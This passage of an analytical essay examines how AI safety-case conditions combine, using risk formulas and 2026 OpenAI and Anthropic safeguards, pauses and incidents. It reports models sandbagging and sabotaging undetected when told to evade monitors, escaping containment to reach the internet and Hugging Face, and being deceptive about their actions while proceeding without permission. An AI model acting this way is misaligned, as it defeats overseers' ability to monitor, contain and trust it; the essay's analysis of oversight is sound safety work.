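A commitment made in advance can also be too strict. The developer may have overlooked a good argument, and a regulator that refused to consider it would reject a system that the developer could show is safe. The developer should be able to add a sufficient set of conditions later if it discloses that the set is new and explains why it left the set out before.

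Outside critics can help with problems that an advance statement leaves open. Rushby notes that people are better at criticising others' arguments than their own, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the safety case. The number of objections that a safety case has survived is weak evidence of its quality because, as Rushby points out, a developer can inflate this number by proposing many similar objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing an objection so that reviewers can check them.

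### When the remaining confidence is too low

A regulator that allows a developer to rely on the remaining conditions still has to decide whether they give enough confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a formula that includes the possibility that the argument is wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

R is the overall risk, and P is the confidence that the argument is correct. R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the best estimate of the risk without the argument. R₂ need not be the worst case, since a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.

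Decision-makers can go badly wrong by leaving out the second term. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, which sealed joints in the booster rockets, would perform in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not account for this kind of uncertainty.

Suppose the risk in the release example is the chance that the model leads to a serious attack within a year. The regulator estimates this at 0.1% if the safety claim is true and 5% if it is false, and will accept no more than 0.5%. If tests have shown that C1 is false, and the evidence for the other conditions is as good as before, P is 0.828 and R₂ is 5%:

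0.828 × 0.1% + 0.172 × 5% = 0.94%

This is almost twice the limit. To find how much confidence would be enough, the regulator can set R to 0.5% and solve for P:

P = (5 − 0.5) ÷ (5 − 0.1) = 0.918

The confidence threshold depends heavily on the risk of a serious attack if the claim is false. If that risk were 50% instead of 5%, the developer would need 0.992 confidence. If the risk were above 0.5% even when the claim was true, no amount of confidence would be enough.

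The result is different if nobody has shown C1 to be either true or false, and the assessor still considers it 70% likely. Even if the argument from C2, C3 and C4 fails, the model may be too weak to help attackers. The risk without the argument is then

R₂ = 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%

and the overall risk is

0.828 × 0.1% + 0.172 × 1.57% = 0.35%

This is below the limit, so the regulator's decision depends on whether C1 is false or merely unproven. But it also depends on the 70% figure for C1, a condition that nobody on the team would sign. A cautious regulator could give C1 no credit until the developer produced better evidence, which would return the risk estimate to 0.94%.

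Even with credit for C1, the calculation assumes that the list of hazards is complete. If the assessor has 0.95 confidence in that, and the regulator uses the 5% figure whenever the list is incomplete, the risk is

0.95 × 0.35% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.59%

The release is over the limit again. The developer could look for missing hazards to raise its confidence in the list, or it could reduce the harm that would follow if something in the argument were wrong. For example, if it offered the model only to vetted customers, and this lowered the chance of a serious attack under a false claim from 5% to 2%, the overall risk would be

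0.901 × 0.1% + 0.099 × 2% = 0.29%

The developer would have to show that the vetting works even when the other safeguards have failed, because the 2% figure applies only in that situation.

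## Reading published AI safety arguments

Developers rarely state in advance which sets of conditions would be sufficient. Readers of a published safety argument have to infer this from the words that join the conditions, then check their reading against what the developer did when a condition failed. OpenAI has published several such arguments and had to respond to several failures in 2026.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

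On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only this stage of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They have three pillars:

- Alignment training should make the model act as its developers intend, for example by penalising it when it cheats on a task to earn a higher reward.
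- Containment should keep the model inside a sealed environment.
- Monitoring should detect harmful actions and pause the run before they do damage.

On how these three practices combine, OpenAI writes only that they "should be part of such safety cases". It doesn't specify whether each one is necessary. A developer that follows this advice will include all three and still not know whether it may continue when one of them turns out to be weak.

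A set of conditions can be sufficient only for a particular claim, and OpenAI's definition of a safety case does not specify a claim. OpenAI describes safety cases as "arguments about risk", and the conclusion of such an argument could be that the risk is high. The natural claim for OpenAI's guidelines is that continuing the training run poses no unacceptable risk.

For a run to do harm, the model has to attempt something harmful, get past the containment, and finish before anyone stops it. A perfect version of any one pillar would therefore be sufficient by itself. Real safeguards are imperfect, so which sets of pillars are sufficient depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a run without safeguards would certainly cause harm, and each pillar independently stops 90% of the harm that reaches it. One pillar leaves a 10% chance of harm, two leave 1%, and three leave 0.1%. The developer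 then needs all three pillars if the limit is 0.5%, but any two are enough if it is 2%.

The rule changes again if the pillars differ in strength. If containment stops 99% of harm and the other two still stop 90% each, containment with either of the others leaves a 0.1% chance of harm, but alignment training and monitoring without containment leave 1%. With a limit of 0.5%, the rule is then containment and either alignment training or monitoring. Even the full list could be inadequate if pillars share a common cause of failure. For example, if all three stop 90% but containment and monitoring always fail together, the chance of harm is 1%. OpenAI's wording is compatible with all of these rules.

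Some of the guidelines are stricter. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds for this. A developer that applies such a threshold must stop when the model crosses it, however good the containment is. OpenAI also wants senior leaders to approve a run. In the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi names the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and favours giving many people a veto. If each of the three can refuse, the run needs all three approvals. But an approval adds evidence of safety only if the approver has examined something the others did not.

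thezvi thinks that the guidelines would be a great improvement on current practice, but that following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. On this view, the list has no sufficient set at all, even if every item on it is necessary. He also worries about OpenAI's habit of enumerating the remaining risks, presumably because a list omits whatever nobody thought of.

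### The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". The second phrase could mean that monitoring is also required for safety, or that it adds a margin beyond what safety requires.

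OpenAI uses stronger language in another post about Astra, where it asks for a very high standard of alignment and adds that its safeguards "must" be able to detect and contain harmful actions quickly, "as a second layer of defense". This wording makes both alignment and the safeguards necessary. For the hazard of a misaligned model, the overview is therefore compatible with {alignment} as a sufficient set, while the other post supports only {alignment, detection and containment}.

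In the overview, OpenAI reports stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The "or" joins two ways of failing, so the safety argument has to cover both. Monitoring the model for misaligned behaviour does not replace refusing malicious users. For refusals, OpenAI cites Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them). On either reading, every sufficient set of conditions has to include protection against misuse as well as misalignment.

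The clearest condition in the overview is a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Because this evaluation can block use, it is part of the acceptance rule, and good monitoring would not make up for failing it. OpenAI does not describe monitoring in the same terms.

That difference matters because Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that these findings came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. This reasoning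 makes sense if better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring.

But some of the evidence for better alignment may depend on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the flagging system caught 90 of them, so that Astra received about 45 flags. If the system also catches 90% of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it catches only 45%, Astra misbehaved 100 times and is no better than Sol.

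These rates are invented, and OpenAI also relies on other alignment tests. But if the flagging system looks for signs that Astra has become better at hiding, the comparison is valid only when that system is accurate. A developer could then do without monitoring as a safeguard and still need it to support the claim that the model is aligned.

### How the layers change between stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies on different safety layers at different stages. During training, when alignment is less certain, it depends "more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring". Alignment and system-level controls become more important in deployment. This supports treating sandboxing and monitoring as a sufficient set for training, and a set that includes alignment and system-level controls as sufficient for deployment.

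Words such as "more heavily" leave open whether a less important layer can be missing altogether. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If that requirement is absolute, alignment is also one of the conditions that must be met during training, even though the company trusts it less at that stage.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence during reinforcement learning. "First" may describe when a safeguard acts rather than how much the developer relies on it, since training can prevent an attempt before it reaches the sandbox. The description may therefore be compatible with relying more on sandboxing and monitoring.

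OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that together sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. They must meet this standard before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and starting during development if the capability is "Critical". Any combination that lowers the remaining risk enough is acceptable, so a reader would need OpenAI's estimate of what each safeguard contributes to work out which combinations are sufficient.

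InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a more specific requirement. They want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI proposes criteria that focus on how well people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

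Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If so, {alignment} is not sufficient for such a system. If the proposed criteria set a minimum for monitoring, a developer could not make up for falling below it with better alignment results. OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

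### Anthropic's sketches and Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2024 sketches assume that the model may be capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic includes this assumption to show how dangerous the model might be, and it does not directly affect the safety arguments. In the release example's terms, the sketches argue for safety without relying on C1, whether C1 is false or merely unproven.

In the scenario, the developers also cannot rule out that the model can fake poor results in capability tests or undermine monitoring. Low scores would then not establish that the model is harmless, and a developer relying on monitoring would have to show that it works against a model trying to defeat it. They may have circumstantial evidence that the model is not deceptive, but they have no simple argument for it.

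Anthropic wrote this as a thought experiment. Two years later, OpenAI's tests of Astra found both abilities to some degree in a real model, at least when testers told it to use them. This one fact about a model weakens the arguments from both capability tests and monitoring, even though they might look separate.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It has committed to reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training its model Claude. It will check the sample for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and describe the process in its Risk Reports.

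Anthropic commits here to carrying out a check and reporting how it works, which it could do even if the check found a serious problem. A reader who wants to use "the training data contain no serious conflicts" as a condition in a safety argument therefore needs the result of the check.

The review also provides evidence only about problems that Claude can recognise, because Anthropic aims to find conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect". Training could give Claude a flaw that also prevents it from noticing the data that caused it. People could check for this by examining part of the sample themselves, or by planting known conflicts in it and counting how many Claude finds.

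The commitment initially applies to Anthropic's mainline models. The company intends to extend it to other models in high-stakes use, including internal models it uses for evaluation. Until it does, a safety argument for Claude could rely on the judgement of an evaluating model whose training data the commitment does not cover.

An outside review can help show which parts of a safety argument are necessary. A reviewer might agree with a risk report that the risk is low, but give no weight to a model's review of its own training data. If the rest of the report convinces her, she has found a smaller sufficient set of conditions, and the rejected evidence was unnecessary by her standards. But if she is relying on tests she ran herself, she has replaced one condition with another, and the report's argument still fails as written.

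Rejecting the evidence may also have reduced her confidence from 0.99 to 0.96 when she needed only 0.95. In that case, she didn't need the evidence to reach her verdict, but a second weakness of the same size would change it. She agrees with the conclusion in each of these cases, so to make her verdict useful to others, she has to list the evidence she still relies on, including any that is not in the report.

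### What OpenAI did when safeguards failed

A developer's conduct can show which conditions it treats as necessary, most clearly when only one condition has failed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause of summer 2026, when it paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that existing evaluations missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Because OpenAI made these changes together, outsiders cannot tell whether some of them would have been enough.

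In August, after the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said its "standards for monitoring, alignment, and security" had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it wanted time to meet them. This suggests a separate standard for each safeguard. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the same three as "reinforcing" safeguards that OpenAI adapts to each system, which leaves more room for one to make up for another.

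The details of the August pause favour the stricter reading, at least for containment. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring, but many of the paused Astra workloads still had to wait until the company moved them to more secure environments. Better monitoring did not make up for weak isolation in those cases. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity after a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as in a safety case.

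Even so, by August containment had failed, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath, whom thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A company willing to tolerate one weak safeguard might still have paused when it had two.

The September incident is closer to a case in which only one safeguard failed. A model in training got limited internet access through a gap in its containment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Although monitoring had worked, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

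OpenAI may regard containment as necessary during training. In November the company wrote that, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security, it should train frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring could replace containment, that restriction would be unnecessary.

OpenAI may also have paused because it did not know how far the failure spread. A gap in one restriction is a reason to doubt the others, since the same people may have set them up and tested them in the same way. A developer could accept monitoring as a substitute in principle and still want to inspect the whole system before continuing.

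Alternatively, the company may have had a duty to outsiders to stop. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi also quotes, argues that a developer may train these models only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. On this view, the developer has a duty to contain its models, and detecting a breach quickly does not excuse it. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the possible damage was limited and the developer paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

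These explanations differ on when training may resume. If containment is simply necessary, OpenAI only has to close the gap. If the concern is how far the failure spread, OpenAI also has to inspect the remaining restrictions. Heelan's position requires a guarantee, which even a thorough inspection might not provide.

The September incident is also evidence about how well monitoring works. OpenAI had earlier replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident and partly because of it, so success on the same recording is weaker evidence than success on a new case. The September incident provided only one new case.

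Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In remarks reproduced by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra because it was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI was already monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involved tools, and could presumably have monitored the new model in the same way. By withholding the model, OpenAI acted as if monitoring could not make up for worse alignment at release, which fits the description of alignment as the primary lever.

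Because the model had two faults, the decision does not show whether either alone would have been enough to withhold it. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not settle whether the model met an absolute standard, since a model can be worse than its predecessor and still meet one. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company already selling a better model has a commercial reason to withhold a worse one, even without a safety rule. In November, however, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so it may have had both commercial and safety reasons.

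Announced pauses are also a biased sample. If a safeguard failed and OpenAI carried on, outsiders might never hear about it. In one public case, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though a condition had gotten worse. A pause also doesn't necessarily mean that a condition failed. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said it decided to delay the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks independently of any safety incident.

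OpenAI's conduct gives some support for treating containment during training and alignment at release as conditions that other layers could not replace in 2026. It is much weaker evidence that the company was following a fixed rule. In an essay on its website, OpenAI promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which lets the company decide when that is needed.

### Whether a looser form is good enough

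The criticism by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases leave out much of engineering practice applies in part to OpenAI's guidelines. The guidelines recommend many practices, but a safety engineer would also want a claim and an argument connecting the practices to it. OpenAI comes closer to what Feakins and colleagues want on timing, because it would require documentation before a developer continues a training run, when the developer can still change the system. But training has already begun by then, and in the engineering approach the argument starts during design.

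The looser form has a reasonable defence. Buhl and colleagues want developers to be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. A developer can explain this without the notation or detail of a nuclear safety case. OpenAI adds that AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. If developers published nothing until they could match that rigour, outsiders would have less to criticise.

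thezvi's response to the guidelines shows the value of early publication. He would most like OpenAI to count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even when something prevents it. This affects how much anyone can learn about each layer. If a model attempts something harmful in 10% of runs and containment stops nine attempts in ten, a developer that counts only successful attempts sees incidents in 1% of runs. It might conclude that the model is well aligned when containment is doing most of the work. If containment then failed, the rate would rise tenfold.

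The novelty of AI explains why developers cannot give accurate figures for their confidence, but it does not excuse them from stating how their conditions combine. Barrett and colleagues' example of a seven-day response uses invented figures, but it still shows what happens when one step runs late. Clymer and colleagues likewise made secure weights a prerequisite for control arguments without knowing how likely a theft was.

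OpenAI could do the same for its three pillars. It could write, for example, that training may continue only while containment and monitoring both work, and that better alignment results cannot make up for a failure in either. If the rule proved too strict or too lenient, OpenAI would have to change it openly and give its reasons. Until it states such a rule, a reader of the September guidelines cannot tell whether a training run with good monitoring but a known containment gap should stop.
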